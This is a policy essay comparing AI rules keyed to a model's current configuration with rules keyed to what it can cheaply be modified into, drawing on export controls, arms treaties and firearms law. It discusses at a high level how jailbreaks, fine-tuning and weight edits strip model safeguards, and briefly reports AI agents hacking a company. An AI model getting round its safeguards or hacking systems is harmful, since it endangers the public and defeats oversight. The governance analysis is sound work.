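# Regulating AI by how a system is set up now or by what it can be changed into

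## Current and attainable configurations

Artificial intelligence systems are unusually easy to alter after release. A developer can test a model and find it safe, but a user can then train it a little further, connect it to new tools or find a prompt that gets past its protections. Anyone who writes a safety rule for such systems has to decide whether the rule applies to the system as it stands or to the most dangerous thing that someone could make of it with a given amount of effort.

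In a hypothetical case, a retailer runs a language model that answers customers' questions about orders and refunds. The model refuses to explain how to make a toxic gas. An examiner tries several hundred dangerous requests, gets a refusal almost every time, and passes the model. Then someone with a copy of the model trains it further on a few dozen dangerous questions with full answers. The new version still handles refunds, but it also explains how to make the gas. Whether the examiner was wrong to pass the model depends on which of the two versions the rule was meant to cover.

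The examiner tested the model's *current configuration*: its weights, instructions, tools, safeguards and permissions at the time. The altered copy was an *attainable configuration*, a set-up that a stated actor could reach from the current one within a stated limit of money, time, skill and access. That limit is the *modification budget*.

### The parts of a system

A language model's core is a very long list of numbers, its weights, which come out of training and determine how the model responds to text. People can tune the same weights for almost any application, from a customer service bot to an automated cyberattack, as the Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* points out. The weights are just a computer file. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its model Kimi K3 in July 2026, and the news site Forkast put the download at about 1.56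 terabytes for 2.8 trillion weights.

Ordinary software surrounds the weights. The operator writes standing instructions (the "system prompt"), decides which tools and data the model can reach, and usually adds safeguards. A safeguard is anything that stops a model from using an ability it has. Some safeguards are in the weights, such as a trained habit of refusing, and others are separate programs, such as a classifier that blocks suspicious requests before they reach the model.

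The same weights can be used in quite different systems. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested Kimi K3 both on Moonshot's own service, with the company's filter running, and on another firm's servers, with no such filter. The second set-up also had the model's step-by-step reasoning switched off, so any difference between the results can't be attributed to the filter alone, a common problem in such comparisons.

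A *hosted model* runs on its provider's servers, and customers only exchange text with it. The provider can update, restrict or withdraw the model, and can see who is using it and for what. Anthropic, for example, had the option to withdraw its model Fable 5. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) stresses that nobody can recall such a model. Its users can also leave out any safeguard that is a separate program.

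### Who can change what, and at what price

The easiest way to change a model's behavior leaves its weights alone. A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and anyone who can type to the model can try one. The effort is mostly in repeated attempts. For prompt injection, a related attack that plants instructions in the text a model receives, Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* gives a success rate of about 50% when attackers get ten tries. A provider that learns of a jailbreak can try to block it for all its customers at once, but it has no way to do that for copies on other people's machines.

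A *scaffold* is software around a model that gives it tools, memory or repeated attempts. Anyone with access to a model can build one, whether or not the model is hosted. Most scaffolds add little to what a model can do, but some add a lot. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger and became the first such agent to discover a previously unknown software flaw. Building a complicated scaffold takes expertise and computing time, though far less than training a model does. Its builder can switch it off at any time, but once the design is public, other people can copy it freely.

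*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model. People who hold the weights can do it themselves, and some providers sell it as a service for models whose weights they keep. The cost is small. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports $17.42 and $37.95 for two runs on a small OpenAI model. The training jobs in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026), mostly run on a commercial service from Thinking Machines Lab, cost between $1.73 and about $50. Those jobs were meant to make models safer, but the service charges by the amount of text it processes, so training on the same amount of harmful text would cost the same. In older experiments, removing a model's refusals cost between a few dollars and $200.

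Besides paying for the training run, someone also has to pay to run the resulting model, and one the size of Kimi K3 is too big for home hardware. According to the Combating Terrorism Center article, this is a logistics barrier that will fall as soon as anyone with enough servers offers a stripped version to the public.

Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident. In the 2025 experiments, the researchers trained models on general-purpose instructions with no harmful intent. The open models became more harmful, while the OpenAI model became slightly less harmful. The provider's log recorded a safety check on the finished OpenAI model, which suggests that a host can catch some of the damage before a customer uses the model. Open-weight models have no host to do this. An owner who has kept the original file can go back to it, but repairing the altered version is harder. *Safety Direction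 Adapter* (2026) offers a patch for small open models that have lost safety training this way, but does not claim perfect recovery.

People who hold the weights can also edit them directly to remove the model's capacity to refuse. This needs no further training, though it can make the model worse at other things.

Finally, providers can make a system more or less hazardous through software updates, and they can reverse those updates on a hosted model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, outsiders found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and the company restored the old version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. Software updates can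 also give a weapon more autonomy without any change to its hardware.

### The two rules, written out

Let *s* be the system in its current configuration and *h(s)* its measured hazard, with higher numbers meaning more danger. Let *T* be the limit. Let *M(a, b)* be the set of changes that actor *a* can make with modification budget *b*, and *m(s)* the system after a change *m*.

A **current-configuration rule** requires:

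h(s) ≤ T

An **attainable-configuration rule** requires:

max h(m(s)) ≤ T, over all m in M(a, b)

Leaving the system alone counts as a change that uses none of the budget, so it always belongs to *M(a, b)*. Any system that passes the attainable-configuration rule therefore also passes the current-configuration rule for the same *T*. A larger budget only adds options, so the maximum never falls as *b* grows, and the verdict can change at most once, from pass to fail.

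To put numbers on this, someone has to choose *h*. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen et al., 2025) multiplies how often a model correctly answers test questions about dangerous subjects by how often it complies with dangerous requests. The product is a rough proxy, since it assumes that a model is as accurate on the requests it accepts as on the ones it refuses, but it is good enough for an illustration. The table below applies it to the retailer's model with invented figures and a limit of *T* = 20. The example assumes that the actor has a copy of the weights and that these five changes are the only ones available.

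| Change | Cost | Answers correct | Complies | Hazard | Largest hazard within this budget | Attainable-configuration rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 60% | 5% | 3 | 3 | Pass |
| Fine-tune on refund conversations | $20 | 60% | 10% | 6 | 6 | Pass |
| Jailbreak | $50 | 60% | 25% | 15 | 15 | Pass |
| Fine-tune on dangerous examples | $200 | 60% | 95% | 57 | 57 | Fail |
| Scaffold with web search and retries | $500 | 80% | 5% | 4 | 57 | Fail |
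| Dangerous fine-tune plus scaffold | $700 | 80% | 95% | 76 | 76 | Fail |

Under the current-configuration rule, the model passes at any budget because its hazard of 3 is below the limit of 20. Under the attainable-configuration rule, it passes only if the budget is below $200. If the limit were 60, it would pass for any budget below $700.

On its own, the scaffold barely changes the result, because it gives the model more information but the model still refuses. Combined with the dangerous fine-tune, it produces the worst result in the table, 76, which an examiner who tested each change separately would never see.

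What a model can be changed into depends as much on the actor's access as on their budget. Suppose the retailer's model has the same weights but is hosted, and its provider sells no fine-tuning. A customer with the same $700 can only try the jailbreak or the scaffold. The largest hazard they can reach is 15, so the model passes.

Dombrowski and colleagues define the *safety gap* as how much more hazardous a model is without its safeguards than with them. In the notation above, this is h(m(s)) − h(s), where *m* removes the safeguards. In the two model families they tested, the gap widened as the models got larger. If that pattern holds more generally, testing only the safeguarded version leaves out more of the hazard as models grow.

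Nobody seems to have published *M(a, b)* in exactly this form. Goemans and colleagues describe the closest equivalent. They see developers increasingly asking "what capabilities can an actor with given resources elicit over a given timespan?" instead of "what is the model capable of." They also warn that a developer may be unable to foresee everything that people will build on its model. In practice, a test gives a lower bound on the maximum, because the examiner has tried only some of the changes in *M(a, b)* and somebody else may think of a better one.

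### Behaviour, ability and intended purpose

Arguments about these rules often fail to distinguish between what a system does, what it can do and what its maker intends it to do. The retailer's model, for example, refuses nearly all dangerous requests, though it could answer 60% of them correctly, and its maker intends it to talk about refunds.

An AI system's behaviour depends on its whole configuration and on the user. The Combating Terrorism Center article reports a test of 27 models by Tech Against Terrorism. The testers kept the technical content of each harmful request the same and changed only the stated reason. With no change to the models, compliance was 17% when the user declared a harmful purpose and 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher.

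Researchers call a model's systematic tendencies its *propensities*. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) argues that they must be measured differently from abilities, because more ability never lowers a model's chance of success at a task, whereas a tendency can be too weak or too strong. For example, if a model can choose between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, the second option is worth the most on average, but an overcautious model would take the $10 and a reckless one the 1% chance. Propensities are also easy to change. The method in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) raises or lowers them using only system prompts, so a propensity measured under one set of instructions may not hold under another.

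Ability is harder to observe, because a refusal and a failure can look alike from outside. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition under which a system is able to do something if it would reliably succeed were it to "try". By that standard, the retailer's model was already able to explain the gas before the dangerous fine-tune, which changed its behaviour without adding to its knowledge. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) found a similar difference between ability and behaviour in real models. Two OpenAI models of the time, o1 and GPT-4o, both answered 70–75% of a set of hazardous-chemistry questions correctly. When the team rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. A rule about behaviour would have treated the two models very differently,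 even though their abilities on that test were about equal.

A model's ability isn't fixed either. The scaffold in the table raised the share of correct answers from 60% to 80%, and fine-tuning can teach a model new material as well as help it use what it already learned. A claim about what a model can do is incomplete unless it specifies the model's tools and training.

A system's intended purpose, by contrast, comes from documents. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines it as the use the provider intends, as specified in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Testing the weights therefore can't reveal it, and an outsider can't change it by fine-tuning the model. In CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, Dessislava Savova of the law firm Clifford Chance suggests that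 the provider of a general-purpose system could argue that failing to prevent a high-risk use is different from designing for it. That argument fails if the provider's own documents mention the use.

The Act also uses the term "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which covers uses outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. This goes partway towards an attainable-configuration rule, since it includes uses the provider did not intend. But the definition does not specify how much money, time, skill or access a misuse can require and still count as foreseeable.

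## Choosing what the rule is keyed to

Neither rule suits every system. An attainable-configuration rule can prevent more harm, but it also restricts systems that nobody would have altered. Someone drafting a rule can choose between the two by working through five questions, starting with the change that looks most dangerous.

1. How cheap is the change? If altering the system costs as much as building a dangerous one from scratch, the system gives an attacker little help, and a current-configuration rule will do. Removing a model's refusals for $200 is a very different matter.
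2. Who controls it? If only the provider can make the change, the rule can cover the current configuration and require a new assessment before each change. A stranger with a copy of the weights won't apply for one.
3. Would anyone notice in time? A provider that sells fine-tuning can check what its customers train on. Nobody checks training runs on private machines.
4. Can anyone reverse it? A provider can roll back a hosted model but not downloaded weights, and even a rollback doesn't take back the answers that users already have.
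5. How much legitimate use would the stricter rule cost? A ban on publishing a model's weights would also stop researchers from studying them and companies from adapting them for harmless work.

The case for regulating an AI system by what it can be changed into is strongest when outsiders can make the change cheaply and in private, and nobody can undo it. Even then, the uses lost because of the rule may be worth more than the harm it prevents.

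### A worked example

Suppose that under a current-configuration rule there is a 2% chance each year that somebody makes a harmful change to a certain system, causing $10 billion in harm. Suppose also that an attainable-configuration rule would prevent this harm entirely but cost the system's users $150 million a year in lost benefit. All the figures are invented.

With a 2% yearly chance of $10 billion in harm, the expected harm is $200 million a year. That is more than the $150 million of lost benefit, so the attainable-configuration rule is the better choice. If the yearly chance is 1%, the expected harm falls to $100 million and the rule is no longer the better choice.

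More generally, the stricter rule is worth having when

p × H × e > B

where *p* is the yearly chance of the harmful change, *H* the harm, *e* the share of the expected harm that the rule prevents, and *B* the lost benefit. With *e* = 1, the break-even chance is 1.5%. Real rules prevent less than everything, since an attacker can often turn to another model. At a 2% chance, this rule would have to prevent more than 75% of the expected harm to pay for itself.

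The verdict depends on whether the yearly chance of an incident is 1% or 2%, which is very hard to measure. Ten years without an incident would have a probability of about 90% at 1% and about 82% at 2%, so such a record would give a regulator almost no evidence about which figure was right. AI systems also change far too quickly to provide a decade of comparable data.

Keying the rule to dangerous properties found by testing also has problems. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, points out that researchers still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. Such properties are also likely to arise during training, when they are hardest to assess. And if a law applied only to models with known dangerous properties, developers would have a reason not to look for them.

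A regulator can still run the calculation backwards and ask whether the chance is plausibly above 1.5%. That is easier than estimating the chance exactly, and the answers about cost, control and detection are all relevant to it.

### Judging conduct instead of capability

Some critics think regulators shouldn't judge capability at all. In *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, Ion Stoica (2026) argues that everyone is capable of committing a crime but the law punishes only the act, and he wants AI to be treated the same way. Stoica is a computer scientist at Berkeley and the executive chairman of Databricks and Anyscale, which both have a commercial stake in how strict AI rules are.

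The analogy is weak. Imprisonment harms the person in prison, whereas restricting a model burdens its developer and users, and the worked example already counts that burden as *B*. Societies also restrict dangerous objects, such as explosives, before anyone misuses them. Stoica's own examples of well-regulated human activities include driving and medicine, which both require people to pass a test first. He accepts testing before release as a baseline but objects to treating it as a substitute for monitoring what systems do afterwards.

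His better argument is that a regulator who relies on tests has to anticipate every task, tool and setting, and nobody can predict what a system will do with a tool that doesn't exist yet. This is a problem for a rule based on what a system can be changed into, because an examiner can only try the changes that someone has thought of. But it applies equally to certifying the current configuration, because that system will also get new tools and users.

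Stoica proposes continuous, independent assessment of real-world behaviour, with heavier duties for systems that have more autonomy and impact, and legal protection for companies that disclose incidents and fix them quickly. This could work well for a hosted model. But when someone downloads a model's weights and alters them, often nobody can observe the altered copy, let alone correct it. Liability after the fact also works only if the authorities can find the culprit and the culprit can pay, which is unlikely when the harm is $10 billion.

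The US government chose a capability test the following month, but attached mild consequences to it. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), President Trump's June 2026 executive order gave the Treasury and two security agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of cyber abilities and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The firm warns that officials could widen or narrow the category without telling the public. *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (Washington Technology, 2026) reports that the order encourages companies to give the government access to such models 30 days before release, down from 90 days in an earlier outline, and expressly rules out licensing. Stoica's comparison with imprisonment would fit a licensing scheme better than this order.

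### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to companies instead of models or uses. In their sample wording, a "covered frontier developer" is anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. The law would cover how that company trains, tests, guards and deploys its systems.

One proposal models AI regulation on financial regulation. A bank's mistake can make a safe product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank. A drug usually can't become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve it as a product. AI systems are more like a bank's products than like drugs in this respect.

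Keying the rule to the company would avoid a problem for any rule about models, which is deciding when a changed model counts as a new one. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered company could report regularly on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in the systems it is training, storing or deploying. Between reports, it would disclose any decision likely to bring a large gain in ability or a serious added risk, whether it involved a new model, a fine-tune or a scaffold.

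A rule keyed to what a system can be changed into would also cover combinations of models. In one example, a developer has a powerful autonomous agent without dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model with that knowledge. An examiner might pass each model separately, although the company could connect them in an afternoon.

They discuss two objections. The first is that a company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the limit. They reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat connected companies as one, and that a frontier developer would find it hard to hide. The second is that dangerous abilities may spread to developers far below the limit, and they admit that they have no very good answer to it.

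Entity-based laws have a serious gap for attainable configurations, because a person who removes a model's refusals for $200 will never meet a $1 billion test. The company that published the weights might meet it, so the law could require that company to consider such changes before publishing. The law would still need a modification budget to specify which changes the company must consider.

### Regulating through model specifications

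A *model specification* is a document in which a developer sets out how its model should behave. In *A post-training approach to AI regulation with Model Specs*, published on Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert proposes legally requiring developers to publish one. OpenAI was the only company that had done so when he wrote.

Lambert distinguishes two kinds of misuse. In the first, a user gets a model to do something its developer tried to prevent, for example with a jailbreak. In the second, the user exploits a behaviour that the developer deliberately trained into the model. Lambert thinks it would be reasonable to hold the developer more liable if the second kind became common. He would start with disclosure alone, which reveals few trade secrets because developers don't have to describe their training data.

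A specification is useful for judging a model's current configuration, because an examiner can use it to tell whether a bad answer is a fault or a decision. It doesn't help much in judging configurations the model could be changed into. The retailer's specification would require the model to refuse to explain how to make the gas, and that requirement would still apply to the original after someone had fine-tuned a copy to explain it. Under Lambert's distinction, this is misuse of unintended behaviour, so the developer would bear less of the blame for the cheapest and most dangerous change available.

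The proposal combines easily with regulation of developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that regulation could require a covered company to keep an up-to-date specification for every system it offers to the public, and let the company decide where one model ends and the next begins.

### Training compute as a rough proxy

Existing laws mostly use *training compute*, the amount of arithmetic that goes into training a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). Developers know this number before the model exists. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) gives the thresholds as 10^25 FLOPs in the European Union and 10^26 in California and New York. Illinois also has a frontier-AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

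A compute threshold is a crude attainable-configuration rule. It ignores safeguards, so it treats a model that refuses everything the same as one that refuses nothing if both were trained with the same amount of compute. The compute figure is a guess at how much ability someone could bring out of the weights. It has some basis in *scaling laws*, the finding that a model's prediction errors fall in a regular way as compute, data and model size increase.

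*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, by Matteo Pistillo and colleagues (2025), gives three reasons for using compute: developers can estimate it in advance, regulators can verify it later, and only well-funded organisations can afford large amounts. The article recommends using the threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, not as a measure of risk. It also cites an estimate that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. At that rate, a model that needed 10^26 FLOPs would need only 10^25 about two and a half years later.

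Besides this steady drift, some techniques get more ability out of a given amount of training. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four groups of them. The table gives the paper's estimates, with distillation as the example of reusing one model to train another.

| Technique | What the developer does | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains an existing model further | About 14% more compute brings a measurable general improvement |
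| Distillation | Trains a small model on a larger model's outputs | Up to about 10 times less training compute |
| Model expansion | Adds untrained parts to a trained model, then trains further | 20–76% less training compute |
| Extra inference compute | Has the finished model do more work on each request | 100 to 1,000 times more per request can replace about 100 times the training compute |

Fine-tuning is a loophole when a law counts only the compute used in the original training run. A developer could train a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOPs, fine-tune it with another 2 × 10^25, and pass the 10^26 threshold without any single run reaching it. The EU's law counts cumulative compute, including fine-tuning before release. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, did not make clear whether fine-tuning counted toward the threshold.

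A company could also use distillation to stay below the threshold. It could train a very large model (the "teacher"), never release it, and use its outputs to train a small one for sale. The small model might have similar abilities and still be below the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos would cover any model whose teacher was above the threshold, or lower the threshold tenfold for models made this way. The first option depends on regulators finding out about models that a company hasn't released.

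Model expansion can split training into two runs that are each below the limit, as fine-tuning can, or it can bring the total itself below the limit. Adding up all the runs solves only the first problem, so the paper suggests a lower threshold here too.

Extra inference compute is the hardest to cover because *inference*, which means running the finished model, happens after training. Pistillo and Villalobos would treat a model trained with 10^24 FLOPs as if it had used 10^26 when its developer uses about 1,000 times the usual compute on each request. They note that using that much compute is expensive for a company with many customers. But someone planning a single attack might need only a few requests and could pay for them.

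OpenAI's o1 models, which spent longer working on each question, demonstrated the problem in September 2024. Ball and Ramakrishnan observe that the smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although it was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 FLOPs. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) expects rules based on the scale of *pretraining*, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, to become less effective as progress comes from other sources. The EU can also classify a model based on evaluations or by a European Commission decision, but Caputo thinks regulators with limited staff will rely on the compute figure anyway.

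Newer figures from Anthropic support this. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed the figures in December 2026. Most of the Claude models released that year, including some at the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOPs to train. McCandlish also blamed reliance on that threshold for a gap in regulation after OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California had said the hack did not meet the reporting threshold of its frontier-AI law. Anthropic now recommends a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs.

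Measuring the result of pretraining instead of the resources it used doesn't solve the problem. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Kaplan (2026) replies for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to do things like write code. The Japanese site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 also had about equal losses but scored 127 and 142.5.

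A compute threshold is still a reasonable way to decide which developers to examine first, but it is a poor reason to skip examining a model that falls below it.

### Designing around a chip rule

US export controls show what can happen when a rule depends on one technical setting. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. The rule covered chips that exceeded a limit on processing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The second condition made some sense, because training a large model requires thousands of chips working together.

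Nvidia's leading chip, the H100, exceeded both limits, with a link speed of 900 gigabytes per second. Nvidia then made a version for China, the H800, with a link speed of about 400. The H800 needed no licence, though its processing power for most AI work was the same as the H100's. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s, and its engineers wrote software to use the slower links efficiently.

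The department dropped the link-speed condition in October 2023. It relied instead on total processing performance, along with performance per unit of chip area so that manufacturers couldn't avoid the rule by selling many smaller chips. The H800 was well over the new limit. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, was just under it and had the full 900-gigabyte link speed again. The H20 was much weaker for training but good at running finished models (inference), which mattered more as developers began to rely on it. The government required licences for the H20 too in April 2025, then agreed a few months later to grant them.

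The 2022 rule restricted a setting that Nvidia could easily change and that buyers could partly make up for with software. A drafter considering attainable configurations would have asked how large a model a buyer could train with ten thousand of the permitted chips, and the H800 would have done badly on that test. Even the later rules have a similar weakness, since Caputo lists chip controls among the policies that assume pretraining scale is what matters.

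### The overbreadth objection

Every system would fail a rule about what it could become if the rule set no limit on the budget *b*, because *M(a, b)*, defined earlier, would then include every possible change. Almost any computer could become dangerous if its owner installed the right software, and someone with enough money could fill a warehouse with ordinary machines and train a harmful model on them.

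A rule keyed to what a system can be changed into must state a finite budget for making the change. If the budget is $200 and a week, a laptop passes, because nobody can train a dangerous model from scratch on it within those limits. The retailer's model fails if its weights are available, because someone could make it dangerous within the same limits.

This reply is incomplete because the laptop's owner could download, for free, a model that someone else has already stripped of its refusals. To avoid failing every laptop, the rule has to count only the *marginal risk*, the risk that a system adds to what existing models and tools already allow. If the best free alternative had a hazard of 50 on the earlier scale, the retailer's model, at 57 after the dangerous fine-tune, would add 7.

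The objection also comes up in the debate over compute thresholds. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, warning that a draft bill with a limit of 10^25 FLOPs would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he puts leading models at roughly 10^27, a hundred times higher. Anthropic's disclosure that some of its frontier models used less than 10^26 undercuts that comparison. But Sacks is probably right that a fixed limit will cover more companies each year as computing gets cheaper. California legislators responded to the same complaint in 2024 by adding a minimum training cost of $100 million to SB 1047, which the governor then vetoed.

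Pistillo and Villalobos would spare small developers differently, by counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. For a model at the 10^26 limit, that much fine-tuning would cost over $15 million. They argue that counting all fine-tuning would be impractical because one website alone listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models.

That exemption is sensible in a rule that places duties on whoever modifies a model. It would be a mistake in a rule about what the original developer may release, because removing a model's refusals takes far less than 15% of its training compute. Small changes are the biggest concern for the original developer because the most people can afford to make them.

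## Setting how much modification counts

A rule based on what a system can be changed into has to limit which changes count. Missile export controls, arms treaties and gun laws set such limits in different ways long before AI rules needed them. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have set them in yet another way for AI models.

### What the hardware can do

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a voluntary arrangement to limit the spread of missiles and drones that could carry weapons of mass destruction. It began in 1987 and has 35 members, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*. The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) puts the most sensitive items in Category I, which includes any complete rocket system that can deliver at least 500 kg to a distance of at least 300 km.

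The annex defines these words broadly. An item is "capable of" a use if it is suitable for that use, even if nobody has configured it that way. A missile's range is the greatest distance its design allows with full tanks and the best trajectory, whatever operational restrictions the seller imposes. A manufacturer therefore can't escape the rule by programming the guidance computer to reject targets beyond 250 km. Under the annex, governments reviewing an export should also take account of the ability to trade payload for range.

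Suppose a manufacturer advertises a missile that carries 800 kg for 250 km. The advertised range is below the limit, but a buyer could load only 500 kg, and the missile would then fly farther. How much farther depends on the weight of the missile itself. In the simplest textbook model, which ignores air resistance and assumes that the fuel burns instantly, the range *R* is

R = v² / g, where v = u × ln(m₀ / m₁)

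Here *v* is the missile's speed when the fuel runs out, *g* the acceleration due to gravity, *u* the exhaust speed, *m₀* the mass at launch and *m₁* the mass once the fuel is gone. The table compares two invented missiles that both match the advertisement, with *u* set at 2,300 metres per second.

| | Light missile | Heavy missile |
|---|---|---|
| Empty mass without payload | 1,200 kg | 3,000 kg |
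| Fuel | 1,951 kg | 3,707 kg |
| Range with 800 kg | 250 km | 250 km |
| Range with 500 kg | 315 km | 281 km |
| In Category I? | Yes | No |

An official with only the sales brochure couldn't tell the two missiles apart. The light one belongs in Category I even if nobody has ever flown it with 500 kg. The heavy one doesn't, but it would reach about 349 km with no payload, which probably puts it in the less sensitive Category II.

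The Missile Technology Control Regime decides which modifications count by their kind, not their cost. Its test considers what a rocket could do with a different payload, trajectory or software setting, but not with a bigger engine. This works because engineers can calculate the physical limits of a given rocket. Nobody can calculate the most dangerous thing a language model could do after fine-tuning, so an AI rule can't use this method directly.

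Some of the annex's smaller provisions would be easier to borrow. A system that contains a Category I item counts as Category I, unless nobody could separate, remove or copy the item. Under a similar rule for AI, an otherwise harmless product that shipped with a readable copy of a dangerous model's weights would be as restricted as the weights. The annex also lets a seller send bug fixes for an exported item as long as they don't otherwise improve its performance. Fixes are much harder to tell apart from improvements for AI, as they are for weapons under Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy.

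The annex doesn't control general-purpose software that is already in the public domain. Copying that exemption into an AI rule would be a mistake, because a developer could escape the rule by publishing the model's weights.

### Counting by type

SALT II was a 1979 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union that limited long-range nuclear weapons. Neither country ratified it, but both observed its terms until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. One limit, 1,320 for each side, applied mainly to missiles with MIRVs, warheads that a single missile can send to separate targets.

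Each country checked the other's compliance mostly by satellite. A satellite can photograph a silo but not the missile inside, so negotiators wrote a rule about the silo. Under the wording reproduced in the clause library Law Insider, if a launcher had been "developed and tested" for launching missiles with MIRVs, all launchers of that type counted as if they had been too. The only exceptions were launchers used for tests and training. If a country had 100 silos of one type and kept MIRVed missiles in 40 of them, all 100 counted towards its limit.

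This rule caused a dispute over two Soviet missile fields in Ukraine, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk. Some silos there held MIRVed missiles and others held older missiles with single warheads, and the Americans couldn't reliably tell them apart by satellite. They wanted to count all the silos as MIRVed. The Soviets objected that many contained no MIRVs, but eventually agreed.

For bombers, the treaty gave the owner a way to avoid this result. Aircraft of the same type could count differently if they had "functionally related observable differences", meaning visible features that showed whether a plane could carry out a given mission. A different coat of paint was not enough. The owner had to build the difference in and make it visible to the other side.

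A type rule for AI would treat every deployment of the same weights as dangerous once somebody had made one of them dangerous. A retailer's refund bot, for example, would lose its approval as soon as a copy of the same model with its safeguards removed appeared online. That is harsh on a provider that hosts its model and gives customers no access to the weights. The provider could fairly ask for an exception because it sells no fine-tuning, which an outside auditor could check. A filter on incoming requests would be a much weaker reason for an exception, since the provider could switch it off in seconds without anyone outside seeing.

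The type rule also applies only after a test has taken place. That was reasonable for missiles, because no military would rely on a MIRVed missile that had never flown, and the other side could watch the flights. But someone who fine-tunes a model at home can test it in private.

### Ease of conversion

US firearms law comes closest to a modification budget. The National Firearms Act requires owners to register machine guns, and it defines a machine gun as a weapon that fires automatically, "is designed to" do so, or "can be readily restored" to do so. A rifle that fires one shot at a time can therefore count as a machine gun under the act. The act doesn't define "readily", so judges have had to decide what it means.

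The fullest discussion is in the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. One TRW, Model M14 et al* (2006), a federal appeals court's decision about a rifle that a dealer had rebuilt from cut-up military weapons. The court listed eight considerations from earlier cases:

- the time needed
- how difficult the work is
- the expertise it takes
- the equipment it takes
- whether the parts are available
- the expense
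- how much of the weapon has to change
- whether the work might ruin the weapon

The court treated "readily" as relative to the object. It suggested that a restoration taking ten hours and $500 would count as ready for a car but not for a skateboard.

Less than two months later, the Ninth Circuit decided a case about the same model of rifle, *United States v. TRW Rifle 7.62X51MM Caliber, One Model 14 Serial 593006*. The court relied on the dictionary meaning of "readily" instead of a list and reached the same result. The table shows these two decisions and four earlier ones that the Sixth Circuit judges discussed.

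| Case | Time | Tools, parts and skill | Readily restorable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Woodlan* (1976) | 2 minutes | Not given | Yes |
| *Catanzaro* (1973) | 1 hour | $15 of easily available parts | Yes |
| Ninth Circuit (2006) | 2 hours | Ordinary tools, skilled worker | Yes |
| Sixth Circuit (2006) | Up to 6 hours | Expert gunsmith with machinery | Yes, with one dissent |
| *Smith* (1973) | 8 hours | Properly equipped machine shop | Yes |
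| *Seven Miscellaneous Firearms* (1980) | 4 to 30 hours or more | Expert gunsmith, tools costing up to $65,000, parts unavailable in the US | No |

Time alone doesn't explain the results. In the one case the government lost, the low end of the time range was shorter than the eight hours in *Smith*, but the cost of the tools, the missing parts and the risk of wrecking the weapons counted against the government.

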